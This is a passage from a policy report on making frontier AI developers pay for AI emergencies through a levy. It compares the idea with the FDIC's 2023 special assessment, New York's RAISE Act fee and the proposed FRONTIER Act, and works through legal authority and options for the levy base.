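These add up to almost $5.5 billion, more than three times the deposit, so the FDIC owed the trust nothing. The hindsight argument failed largely because the officers knew at the time that the bank was over its limit and that buying more securities would make this worse. Freeman wrote that the parent had chosen to run the bank through its own officers and policies and "must live with the consequences" (Stempel, 2026, *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse*).

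The trust also blamed the FDIC for selling the securities at a loss. The banks paying the special assessment have no control over the sales but must cover a larger loss if the FDIC sells badly. Freeman found that the FDIC had received fair market value. Keeping the securities would have cost at least $2 billion a year, because they earned less than financing them would have cost.

The victory still depended on another court. The FDIC had not filed a claim in the parent's bankruptcy, and the trust argued that it had therefore lost its right to setoff. A bankruptcy judge rejected this argument in August 2024. His ruling meant that a creditor could miss the deadline for claims and still use setoff to defend itself (American Bankruptcy Institute, *Defensive Setoff Right is Preserved Without Proof of Claim*). The trust appealed to the Second Circuit, which heard the case in January 2026 (Archer,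 2026, *SVB Says FDIC Can't Claim Setoff In $1.9B Fight*).

The FDIC also raised the defense of unclean hands, which bars a claim by someone who has acted in bad faith. It argued that this defense would still apply even if the Second Circuit took away its right to setoff. Freeman rejected the defense because the FDIC had not proved that the misconduct was willful or directly connected to the claim. If the Second Circuit had then ruled for the trust, the FDIC could have lost the whole $1.71 billion despite winning the trial. In September 2026 the Second Circuit ruled for the FDIC, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Says FDIC Need Not File Claim To Save SVB Setoff*.

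Neither ruling automatically lowers any bank's premiums. The FDIC has to wait for a settlement or a judgment that can no longer be appealed. No news outlet appears to have reported an appeal of the trial ruling.

If the ruling stands and the FDIC's other loss estimates do not change, the loss to recover will fall to about $15.0 billion, and banks will get back about 10 percent of what they paid. Birch's offset would be about $27 million. If its regular premium were $10 million a quarter, it would pay nothing for two quarters and about $3 million in the third. Banks will get less back if the FDIC raises those estimates.

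Setoff can only cancel the deposit, so it does not recover the rest of the almost $5.5 billion. The FDIC is also suing 17 of the bank's former executives and directors for billions of dollars, as Stempel noted. Any money it wins would reduce the loss further, but 17 people and their insurers probably could not pay the full amount.

The case shows how damages and a levy can work together. The industry paid first, and the FDIC then used the courts to move part of the cost to the company at fault. More than three years passed between the bank's failure and the trial ruling, so damages alone could not have paid for the rescue when it happened.

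### Preventing banks from escaping the bill

Banks paid the charge over two years, which gave them time to look for ways to owe less. The charge was based on deposits from December 2022, so the most obvious way was to revise the figures they had reported for that date.

The FDIC limited this by using each bank's figures as they stood on November 2, 2023. It accepts later changes only if they result from its own review of banks' reporting or if that review confirms them. A correction applies from the first payment onward. If the review finds after four payments that Birch wrongly left out $10 billion of deposits, Birch owes another $3.36 million for each of the four quarters, or $13.4 million plus interest, on its next bill. A bank that reported too much gets a credit with interest.

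The review seems to have increased the assessment base considerably. The actual payments imply a base of about $6.3 trillion, compared with $6.0 trillion when the Board adopted the rule. The base uses deposits from a fixed date, so it most likely grew because banks had to put back deposits they had left out. This returned it to roughly its level before the 2023 revisions. At the original rate, the larger base would have raised about $0.6 billion more over eight payments.

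When one bank buys another, it takes over the other bank's remaining payments and any later shortfall assessment, even if the buyer owed nothing itself. The buyer also receives any offset. Mergers reduced the number of banking organizations subject to the assessment from 114 to 110 by September 2025 without cancelling the acquired banks' obligations.

Under the rule, a bank that gave up its deposit insurance during the two years had to pay all its remaining instalments on its final bill. The protection is weaker now that the eight payments are over, because a bank that leaves before the FDIC announces a shortfall assessment does not have to pay it. The FDIC would divide the shortfall among the banks still insured. But the departing bank would lose any offset, and few banks that rely on ordinary depositors could give up insurance just to avoid one more charge.

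## The legal power to charge AI developers

The FDIC could bill banks for the 2023 rescue because the law already required it to recover such losses from the industry. No US law gives any government a similar power over frontier developers, so a levy for AI emergencies would need a new statute. New York will start charging developers in 2027 for the cost of an AI oversight office, but it cannot use that charge to pay for an emergency.

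### New York's charge

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires frontier developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed extensive amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

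The amendments are in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. They impose a charge on "large frontier developers," which are companies that meet two tests:

- They have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.
- Together with their affiliates, they had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year.

The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Each large developer must register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay a "pro rata" share of the cost of administering the law. A developer that does not pay may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

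This ban is a much stronger threat than the fines. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to register or to correct false information. That comes to $365,000 a year, or about 0.07% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. If a developer pays late, the office can also demand an additional amount equal to what the developer owes.

"Pro rata" normally means in proportion to something, but the law does not specify what. Suppose the office costs $6 million a year and six developers have to pay. Each would owe $1 million if they split the cost equally, but a developer with half of the group's revenue would owe $3 million if they split it by revenue. The department has broad power to make rules under the Act, so it can choose how to divide the cost.

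The same department already charges virtual currency firms for their supervision. Its original 2015 licensing rules for those firms had no provision for recovering costs, according to Dodd Frank Update, and it added one in 2023.

New York's AI charge will probably be small at first. The state's AI oversight office hired its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By mid-November the office had opened registration, and the state's attorney general had announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

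### What New York can't bill for

Suppose a frontier model disrupts hospitals and power stations across New York, and the state spends $1.2 billion on the response. The charge on developers covers only the cost of "administering the obligations imposed by this article." The AI office can charge them for the hours its staff spend reading incident reports, because the Act requires those reports, but not for police overtime, emergency generators or repairs to hospital computers.

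The department cannot solve this by writing a broader rule, because its power is limited to carrying out the Act. New York's courts also expect a regulatory fee to stay reasonably close to the cost of regulating. If a fee far exceeds that cost, they may treat it as a tax, which only the legislature can authorize.

The state could sue the developer instead, because the RAISE Act leaves existing legal claims in place. But American courts usually refuse to make a wrongdoer pay for ordinary emergency services unless a statute allows it. After the 1977 blackout in New York City, the city sued Consolidated Edison, the electricity company, for the cost of police, firefighters and other emergency workers. Another case had already established that the company was grossly negligent. The state's highest court still rejected this part of the claim in 1984, reasoning that the public normally pays for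 these services and that any change was up to the legislature. The city could claim only for damage to its own property.

The federal government's one relevant power comes from the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster relief law, which lets it recover response costs from anyone who intentionally causes a disaster or emergency that the President has declared. A criminal who used a model to attack the power grid would owe those costs but could probably pay little of them, and a developer that had only been careless would owe nothing under the Act.

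### Federal proposals

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Like New York's law, it would charge large frontier developers a fee and forbid them to operate without paying it.

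| | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train the model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Size of the developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development, both over 36 months |
| Costs that the charge covers | Administering the whole law | Administering the registration system |
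| Fine for not registering | $1,000 a day | $10,000 a day |

A developer that spent $5 billion on training but earned only $20 million would owe neither charge, even though its model might be as dangerous as any other.

The federal fee would cover even less than New York's. The Commerce Department would have to review incident reports, license auditors and issue emergency orders, but the fee would pay only for registering developers and publishing a list of them. Congress would have to fund the rest from general taxes.

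The bill would also make the largest developers hire licensed auditors, which it calls independent verification organizations. This requirement would apply to developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over 36 months. The auditors would report at least every six months, and would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would pay for this work directly, so it would cost the government little. But the government could not recover money from a careless auditor after a disaster, because the bill makes licensed auditors immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct.

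The Secretary could respond to an imminent catastrophic risk with an emergency order suspending or restricting a model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. The developer would lose revenue while it complied, but the bill would not require it to repay what the government spent on the emergency.

The bill includes penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying an order. These depend on how long the developer disobeys, not on how much the government spends on its response. If the government spent $1.2 billion and the developer shut down its model as soon as it was ordered to, the penalty would be zero. The maximum penalty for a single violation would take 120 days to reach $1.2 billion.

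According to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), the FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released that proposal on June 4 as a 269-page draft for public comment (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026)). The draft provided for $100 million a year plus license fees. Neither amount would rise with the cost of an emergency, so they could support a permanent oversight body but could not recover the cost of a large response.

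Congress is unlikely to pass either proposal this year. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

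Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, but at the start of December it was still unclear what they would do about AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 normally needed to overcome a filibuster. The President could also veto a bill.

### Would federal law end New York's charge?

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. The draft Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That would probably have suspended the RAISE Act and the charge that funds it.

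The FRONTIER Act's ban on state rules is narrower but has no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risks. The ban also covers some registration requirements, but the bill does not mention state charges.

New York could argue that its charge survives because billing developers for office costs does not regulate transparency or audits, but this argument would probably achieve little. If the state can't enforce the Act's main duties, it will have almost nothing left to administer, and so almost no costs to recover from developers.

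A better argument for New York is that its obligations would not be "new" if they were already in force when Congress passed the bill. The sponsors clearly intended otherwise. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the RAISE Act among the bill's targets, along with a California law that was already in force. A court might still give more weight to the statute's words than to the summary, so Congress should delete "new" or explain it.

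The bill would leave general state laws in place if they do not target AI developers. New York could therefore still sue a developer for damage to state property, as it could any other company.

President Trump has also ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and DWT thinks the RAISE Act could be a prime target. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Unless Congress acts, the agencies will have to persuade a court that New York's law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution.

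### Fee or tax?

A fee normally pays for something the government does for the payer, or for the cost of regulating the payer. A tax raises money for public needs, whether or not the payer gets anything in return. The difference matters most when an agency tries to charge an industry without a statute that specifically authorizes the charge.

A 1952 federal law lets agencies charge for services. The Federal Communications Commission once used it to charge cable companies 30 cents a year per subscriber, to recover the cost of regulating cable television. In 1974 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency using this law could charge a company only for the value the company itself received. Charging it for benefits to the general public would in effect be a tax.

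An emergency response to a dangerous AI model would mainly benefit the public. Developers might also benefit, for example if the response prevented a panic that would have led customers to abandon all AI products. But that benefit would be very hard to quantify, and the 1952 law does not let an agency simply divide its total costs among developers.

Congress can avoid the problem by authorizing the charge directly. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld a law that made pipeline companies pay for the government's pipeline safety programs. The Court did not need to decide whether the payments were fees or taxes, because Congress's instructions to officials were clear enough for either. This is probably the closest precedent for an AI levy, though the pipeline companies were paying for routine regulation, not an emergency.

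The label can still affect how Congress passes the law. The Constitution requires bills for raising revenue to start in the House of Representatives. The Court held in 1990 that this rule does not apply to a charge that funds one particular program, but starting the bill in the House would avoid the argument.

States face additional limits. A state can tax a company that operates nationwide only on a share of its business that fairly reflects what it does in that state. If New York charged a developer on its worldwide revenue to pay for an emergency in New York, the developer would have a strong constitutional objection.

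### How much Congress can leave to an agency

Nobody can know in advance what an AI emergency will cost, so Congress would have to let an agency set the final amount of the levy. The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* makes that delegation much easier to defend.

Congress told the FCC to collect money from telephone companies to subsidize service for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The FCC adjusts the rate every quarter, and companies pay billions of dollars a year. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that Congress had given away its power to tax by setting neither a rate nor a maximum.

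The Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. The statute called for "sufficient" funding, which the majority read to mean that the FCC had to collect enough to pay for the programs and no more. Congress had also described what kinds of service the money could support and who should benefit. The majority saw no need for a dollar limit, partly because Congress could satisfy such a requirement by setting a figure too high to have any effect.

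The law behind the FDIC's special assessment also uses the word "sufficient." Congress could tell an agency to collect an amount sufficient to cover the government's reasonable costs in an AI emergency, but the word would limit the agency only if the statute carefully defined those costs. A bank's failure produces a loss that accountants can measure, whereas an agency could describe almost any spending on computer security as part of an AI emergency.

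The three dissenters thought Congress had to decide more of the tax itself. Congress could set a maximum for the levy to protect it in case their view later prevails, but someone else would then have to pay any cost above the maximum, as with the cap on liability for nuclear accidents.

In the same ruling, the Court allowed a private company to estimate how much money the telephone program needs, because the FCC makes the final decision. An AI agency could likewise ask an outside body to calculate each developer's share, as long as the agency approved the bill.

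### Emergency powers do not include a power to charge

A President facing an AI emergency might prefer to charge developers immediately under an existing emergency law. The Supreme Court's February 2026 decision in *Learning Resources v. Trump* made this much harder.

President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a President "regulate" imports during a declared emergency. The Court ruled six to three that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. A tariff is a kind of tax, and the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. When Congress hands part of that power to the President, it normally does so explicitly and sets limits.

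By then, importers had paid well over $100 billion in these tariffs. This shows how risky it is to collect money before establishing the legal authority to do so. A government that had already spent an unlawful AI levy on its emergency response might have to find the same amount again for refunds.

Congress can give officials the power to charge along with the power to act, but it must word the law carefully. In 1976 the Court allowed a President to charge license fees on imported oil under a different trade law, which let him take the action he thought necessary to "adjust" imports that threatened national security. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model, but it does not mention charges. After the tariff ruling, a court would be very unlikely to read the Act as letting the Secretary bill the industry.

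### Charging for an emergency that has already happened

Congress could wait for an emergency and then pass a levy to pay for it. The main constitutional obstacle is the Supreme Court's 1998 ruling in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel*.

Eastern Enterprises had stopped mining coal itself in 1965. In 1992 Congress required it to help pay for the health care of retired miners who had once worked for it, at an estimated cost of $50 million to $100 million. Five of the nine justices ruled for the company, but for different reasons. Four thought the law took Eastern's property without compensation, because it imposed a severe burden on a few companies based on conduct from decades earlier, and Eastern could not have foreseen it. The fifth did not see the law as a taking, but thought it was so retroactive that it violated due process.

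Because the majority was divided, the ruling gives lower courts limited guidance. The Court has been more tolerant of taxes that are retroactive for only a short period. In 1994 it upheld an estate tax change that reached back about 14 months, because Congress had acted promptly and for a legitimate purpose.

A company's chances of defeating a retroactive AI levy would therefore depend heavily on its history. Suppose a model causes an emergency in 2030, and Congress then charges every company that has trained a frontier model since 2025. A company that left the business in 2027 and had nothing to do with the emergency would have a complaint much like Eastern's. A company still training frontier models in 2030 would have a weaker complaint, and the developer that caused the emergency would have the weakest.

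Congress could avoid most of the difficulty of charging developers retroactively by passing the levy before an emergency. In 2023 the FDIC charged banks according to deposits they had held before the rescue, but since 1991 the law had provided that banks might have to pay for one. Congress could likewise base an AI levy on past revenue, as long as the duty to pay already existed when the emergency began.

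### What a valid statute would need

A statute written before an emergency would have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge if it included the following clauses:

1. **A definition of an AI emergency.** The RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act both describe catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. A levy could use the same figures, but it should also cover a danger that the government stops before anyone is hurt. A named official should have to declare the emergency and give reasons in writing.

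2. **The companies that must pay.** Congress should identify them by tests that they can check for themselves, and tell the agency what to consider when it divides the bill. Developers that leave the business should owe money only for emergencies that began while they were still in it.

3. **The costs they must cover.** These might include emergency staff, computing, repairs to public systems and grants to states. The agency should collect an amount sufficient to cover reasonable costs, and no more. It should also have to subtract anything the government recovers from the developer at fault.

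4. **Permission to spend the money.** Federal agencies must normally hand the money they receive to the Treasury, and cannot spend it without an appropriation from Congress. The statute should therefore create a separate account, authorize spending from it, and let the agency borrow from the Treasury until developers pay. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a standing source of funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It held that an appropriation needs only to identify where the money comes from and what it is for.

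5. **A way to dispute the bill.** The government can require developers to pay first and argue afterwards, provided that they get a fair hearing and a refund if they win.

6. **A penalty for not paying.** New York's ban on operating is a useful model. But the FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict or place conditions on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If that bill became law, a levy statute should refer to this provision and make clear that officials can still suspend a developer that does not pay.

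7. **A rule for the states.** Congress should decide whether states can bill developers for their own emergency costs or must claim them from the federal levy. Without such a rule, a developer might have to pay twice for the same police overtime, or a state might find that federal law had taken away its power to charge without giving it any of the money.

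## Designing a levy for an AI emergency

A law that makes frontier developers repay the cost of an AI emergency has to define that cost and divide it among them. Only a handful of companies would pay, so the size of the bill matters much more than it did for banks. Developers could easily repay $1 billion, but $500 billion is several times what they earn in a year.

### Deciding which costs to recover

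Suppose attackers use a frontier model to find unknown flaws in software that hospitals, water utilities and local governments across the United States rely on. Thousands of systems fail within days. The government sends out repair teams and orders the developer to take the model offline.

Attackers have already automated much of this kind of work. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI systems, describes a spying campaign that the developer Anthropic reportedly caught in November 2025, in which Chinese state-backed attackers used its Claude model to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Models can also help with repairs. Using Anthropic's Mythos model, Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes for its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025.

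The table gives invented costs for the attack, along with the part of each that a levy could reasonably recover.

| Cost | Total | Amount to recover |
|---|---|---|
| The government's emergency response | $2.5 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Repairs to public systems | $6.0 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Losses of private hospitals, businesses and households | $40.0 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Revenue the developer loses while its model is offline | $8.0 billion | None |
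| **All costs** | **$56.5 billion** | **$10.0 billion** |

The emergency response most resembles a bank loss, because the government pays out money and has invoices for it. The levy should cover only the extra spending, so the table leaves out $0.5 billion of salaries that the government would have paid anyway. The FDIC likewise left the ordinary cost of the two bank failures out of its 2023 special assessment.

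Repairs also produce invoices, but some of those invoices include the cost of improvements. If a city replaces a 12-year-old control system with a much better one, developers should pay only for what the city lost. Otherwise, a city that had neglected its security for years could end up better off than before the emergency. The table therefore leaves out $1.5 billion of improvements. The government should also subtract anything the cities' own insurers pay.

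Compensation to third parties is harder to calculate. The FDIC can look up what it owes a depositor, but there is no record of how much a shop lost because its customers stayed at home. The attacks of September 11, 2001, caused about $56 billion in direct loss of life and property in today's money, according to Trout and colleagues. They put the total cost at about $150 billion, including lost economic output, and most of it came from the effect of fear on consumers.

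No fund could calculate each person's share of a loss like that. The statute should list the payments it allows, such as emergency grants to hospitals and compensation for documented property damage up to a fixed limit. The agency could then estimate the claims and record them as a debt, much as the FDIC records the expected cost of bank failures. In the example, these payments come to $3.5 billion, and victims would have to seek the rest of their $40 billion in losses from insurers or the courts.

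*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) suggests handling such claims through a fund, so that victims would not have to fight the developer in court. Victims who accepted an award would give up their right to sue. This would pay people faster, but the levy statute should let the government take over the claims they give up. Otherwise the developer at fault would escape those claims at its competitors' expense.

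Losses from taking a model offline can be as large as the whole bill. Anthropic had $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). If an order stopped all its sales for 45 days, it would lose about $8.3 billion of revenue. But the government would not have spent that money, so a government fund would have no expense to record. Adding this loss to the levy would also make competitors compensate the company whose model caused the emergency.

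The same goes for customers who lose access to the model and investors whose shares fall. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act already excludes investors' losses by not counting a fall in the value of shares as property damage. Officials should consider all these losses before they order a model offline, but the levy cannot cover them.

Officials would also have to show that AI caused the emergency. This would be easier for an industry levy than for a lawsuit, because they would need to show only that some frontier model contributed materially to the attack, not which one. Identifying the model could take years if the attackers used several or deleted their records. The government could bill the industry in the meantime and sue the developer at fault later.

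### Choosing a base for the charge

The FDIC split the cost of its 2023 rescues among banks based on their uninsured deposits. Banks already reported this figure, and it was a reasonable measure of how much each had at stake in a run. For AI companies, no single figure is both already reported and a reasonable measure of what each has at stake in an emergency.

Open-weight models are a particular problem for any levy base. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. An attacker can use such a model without paying or notifying the developer.

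| Base | Can officials measure it? | Does it track danger? | Can developers manipulate it? | Does it reach open-weight and foreign developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Yes, from audited accounts | Weakly | Somewhat, through partners and affiliates | It reaches foreign firms' American sales, but not free models |
| Training compute | Mostly from developers' own records | Partly, but less as training becomes more efficient | Yes, by training small models on the output of large ones | Yes in principle, but officials can't easily check it abroad |
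| Usage | Only if the law defines the unit | Weakly | Yes, by changing how they count | It reaches companies that host models, but not private users |
| Assessed risk | Not reliably yet | Best, if the tests are good | Yes, by preparing models for the tests | Yes, if officials can test the model, but foreign firms may not pay |

**Revenue** is the easiest base to levy, but a developer's bill can depend heavily on how it accounts for sales. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and treats the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, puts OpenAI's annualized revenue in October at about $50 billion by its own method and about $70 billion by Anthropic's. At a 5 percent rate, OpenAI would owe about $2.5 billion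 or $3.5 billion. The statute could avoid this difference by counting what the final customer pays, whoever sells the service.

The date of the revenue figures matters even more, because AI revenue changes so quickly that year-old figures can be badly wrong. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion in the year to September 2026, as Ehsan reported in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026). If Anthropic and OpenAI were the only payers, OpenAI would owe about 37 percent of the bill based on the latest quarter's revenue, but about 70 percent based on revenue from a year earlier. A levy should use revenue from before the emergency, as the FDIC did with deposits, but the last complete quarter would be better than the previous calendar year.

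The levy should count only revenue from frontier models, because large technology companies such as Google earn most of their money from other products. Officials would then have to decide how much of the price of a search ad or an office program comes from the AI inside it. A levy based on revenue would also miss models that developers use only internally. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal AI law by Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that these models can become dangerous before the public has access to them (ARI).

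**Training compute**, the number of operations used to train a model, works better for deciding who pays than for deciding how much. New York's threshold of 10^26 operations leaves out thousands of small companies and counts compute used to modify a model after its first training. But ARI calls compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, because better methods let developers get the same results with less of it. Under a levy proportional to compute, a developer that trained an equally dangerous model with half the compute would halve its bill, and a company that had trained a large model but not yet sold anything might owe billions.

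**Usage** is usually measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Different models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so a developer could reduce its bill by using longer tokens. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, head of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, says in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) that it is hard even to work out what one token is.

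A flat charge per token could also be far too high. Tom Steyer, then a candidate for governor of California, proposed charging "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data without saying what fraction. Even a hundredth of a cent per token would add $100 to the price of a million tokens, which a company can use in a few long tasks.

A House bill, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, would avoid some of this difficulty by taxing the value of tokens instead of their number. It would charge the higher of a tax on that value and a tax on AI revenue. It would also tax some transactions between affiliated companies, which would make it harder to hide revenue by selling cheaply to a sister company, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.

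The bill is also one of the few proposals to deal with open-weight models. A company that deploys one would pay the tax if it used the model to cut workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). An emergency levy would need a different condition, since a model that replaces no workers can still help an attacker. The levy could charge cloud companies that host open-weight models for paying customers, but it would miss anyone who runs a model on their own machines.

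Electricity is another way to measure usage. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed charging data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Officials can read electricity meters, which also record the power that open-weight models use. But a meter reading doesn't separate the power used by a frontier model from the power used by a video service in the same building, and a developer can avoid the charge by using data centers abroad.

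**Assessed risk** would be the fairest base if officials could measure it. Trout and colleagues explain that insurers can't measure it from past claims because the length of the tasks AI systems can complete alone doubles about every four months, so old data quickly become useless. They propose basing insurance prices partly on how well a system performs in safety tests. Governments could share summary scores from secret tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks or weapons.

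A levy that relied too heavily on these scores would give developers a reason not to look for dangers. If a developer's own tests revealed a dangerous ability and that raised its bill by $1 billion, it might test less thoroughly next time. ARI's plan would never penalize a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, and a levy should follow the same rule by using only the government's tests. The scores could then adjust each developer's rate by perhaps a fifth in either direction.

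Revenue from frontier models is probably the best main base, even though it is a poor measure of danger. It shows roughly which companies have money coming in, and auditors already check most of it. The law could use training compute to decide which companies pay and government tests to adjust their rates. Foreign developers would owe the levy on their American sales, and the threat of losing those sales would give them a reason to pay. A foreign developer that gives its model away would pay nothing under any definition of revenue.

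### Working out a $10 billion bill

Suppose the government wants to recover the cyberattack's $10 billion cost over two years. Three fictional developers, Heron, Kestrel and Wren, have annual revenues of $60 billion, $40 billion and $5 billion. Each can deduct $0.5 billion from its revenue, so that a company just above New York's revenue threshold owes little.

The deductions leave a base of $103.5 billion. The government needs $5 billion a year, so the rate is $5 billion divided by $103.5 billion, or about 4.8 percent.

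| Developer | Revenue after deduction | Yearly bill | Yearly bill if Heron fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | $59.5 billion | $2.87 billion | Nothing |
| Kestrel | $39.5 billion | $1.91 billion | $4.49 billion |
| Wren | $4.5 billion | $0.22 billion | $0.51 billion |
| Total | $103.5 billion | $5.00 billion | $5.00 billion |

If Heron's model caused the emergency and Heron goes bankrupt before paying anything, the base falls to $44 billion and the rate rises to about 11.4 percent. Kestrel and Wren would each owe more than twice as much, although neither had done anything wrong.

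The burden on Kestrel would depend on where Heron's customers went. If half of Heron's revenue moved to Kestrel, Kestrel's revenue would rise to $70 billion and its $4.49 billion bill would be about 6.4 percent of that. If the attack instead frightened customers away from AI and Kestrel lost a third of its revenue, the bill would be almost 17 percent of what remained.

If Heron survived, the government could sue it. Any damages for costs the levy covers would reduce the levy, so if Heron paid $4 billion at the start, the three developers would share only $6 billion and the rate would fall to 2.9 percent. If Heron paid after the levy had ended, the government would probably have to refund the developers in cash, because they pay no regular premiums that it could reduce instead.

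Even a rate of 4.8 percent could be hard to pay, because a company with high revenue can still have low profits or losses. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $11.6 billion of revenue and an operating profit of $974 million. A levy at this rate would have taken about $550 million, more than half of that profit. In the third quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, and the levy would have added about $810 million to it.

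OpenAI is in a weaker position. Dina reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that the company's adjusted losses widened in the third quarter and that it remained far from profitable. By contrast, the FDIC found that the whole 2023 special assessment would cost the average bank that paid it about 20% of its profits for one quarter.

These losses partly reflect a choice to grow. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term computing in the quarter it lost money, so it could have paid the levy by buying less. It was also preparing to sell shares for as much as $64.4 billion. But it had promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing, and a developer with commitments like that could quickly run short of cash if customers and investors left after an emergency.

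### Why the industry is a small pool

Anthropic and OpenAI together had about $27 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $108 billion a year at that pace. OpenAI's share was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Other frontier developers would add to the total, but $100 billion is a reasonable round figure for estimating what a levy could raise.

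| Bill | Yearly rate over two years | Yearly rate over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| $16.7 billion | 8.35% | About 1% |
| $500 billion | 250% | About 29% |

The rates assume that revenue stays at $100 billion a year. Those for 30 years include interest at 4 percent.

The middle bill equals the FDIC's latest estimate of what it had to recover from the 2023 rescue. Banks paid that with little trouble, but it would take more than 8 percent of AI developers' revenue for two years. The largest bill is not an extreme guess, since Trout and colleagues consider direct losses of hundreds of billions of dollars possible. They put the direct health-related losses of the COVID-19 pandemic at more than $10 trillion for the United States alone. A government would pay only part of such losses, but even a small part could exceed what the industry earns.

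Banks also had four advantages that AI developers lack:

- **A standing fund.** An AI agency would have to borrow before it could send out the first repair team.
- **Assets to sell.** After a cyberattack, the government would own some used equipment and a large number of invoices.
- **An existing measure of exposure.** No regular report shows how much danger each developer creates.
- **More than a hundred payers.** Birch Bank owed about 1.6 percent of the special assessment, so its failure would have raised the other banks' bills by less than 2 percent. Heron's failure raised its competitors' bills by 135 percent.

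Because there are so few developers, they are also more likely to get into trouble together. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. An emergency involving one of them could make customers distrust the others, so the industry's revenue might fall just when the government needed to collect the levy. By contrast, much of the money that depositors moved in 2023 went from one American bank to another, so it stayed within the group that had to pay.

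### Growth, long loans and a limited first layer

Developers' revenue may soon be much higher. Anthropic and OpenAI increased their combined annualized revenue from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). If the industry's revenue reached $400 billion a year, paying the $16.7 billion bill over two years would take about 2 percent of revenue each year.

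Counting on this growth would be risky. OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion from September to November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), and Anthropic has warned investors that its own growth will slow, possibly sharply. As revenue grows, more hospitals and utilities also usually depend on the models, so the possible damage may grow as fast as the industry's ability to pay for it.

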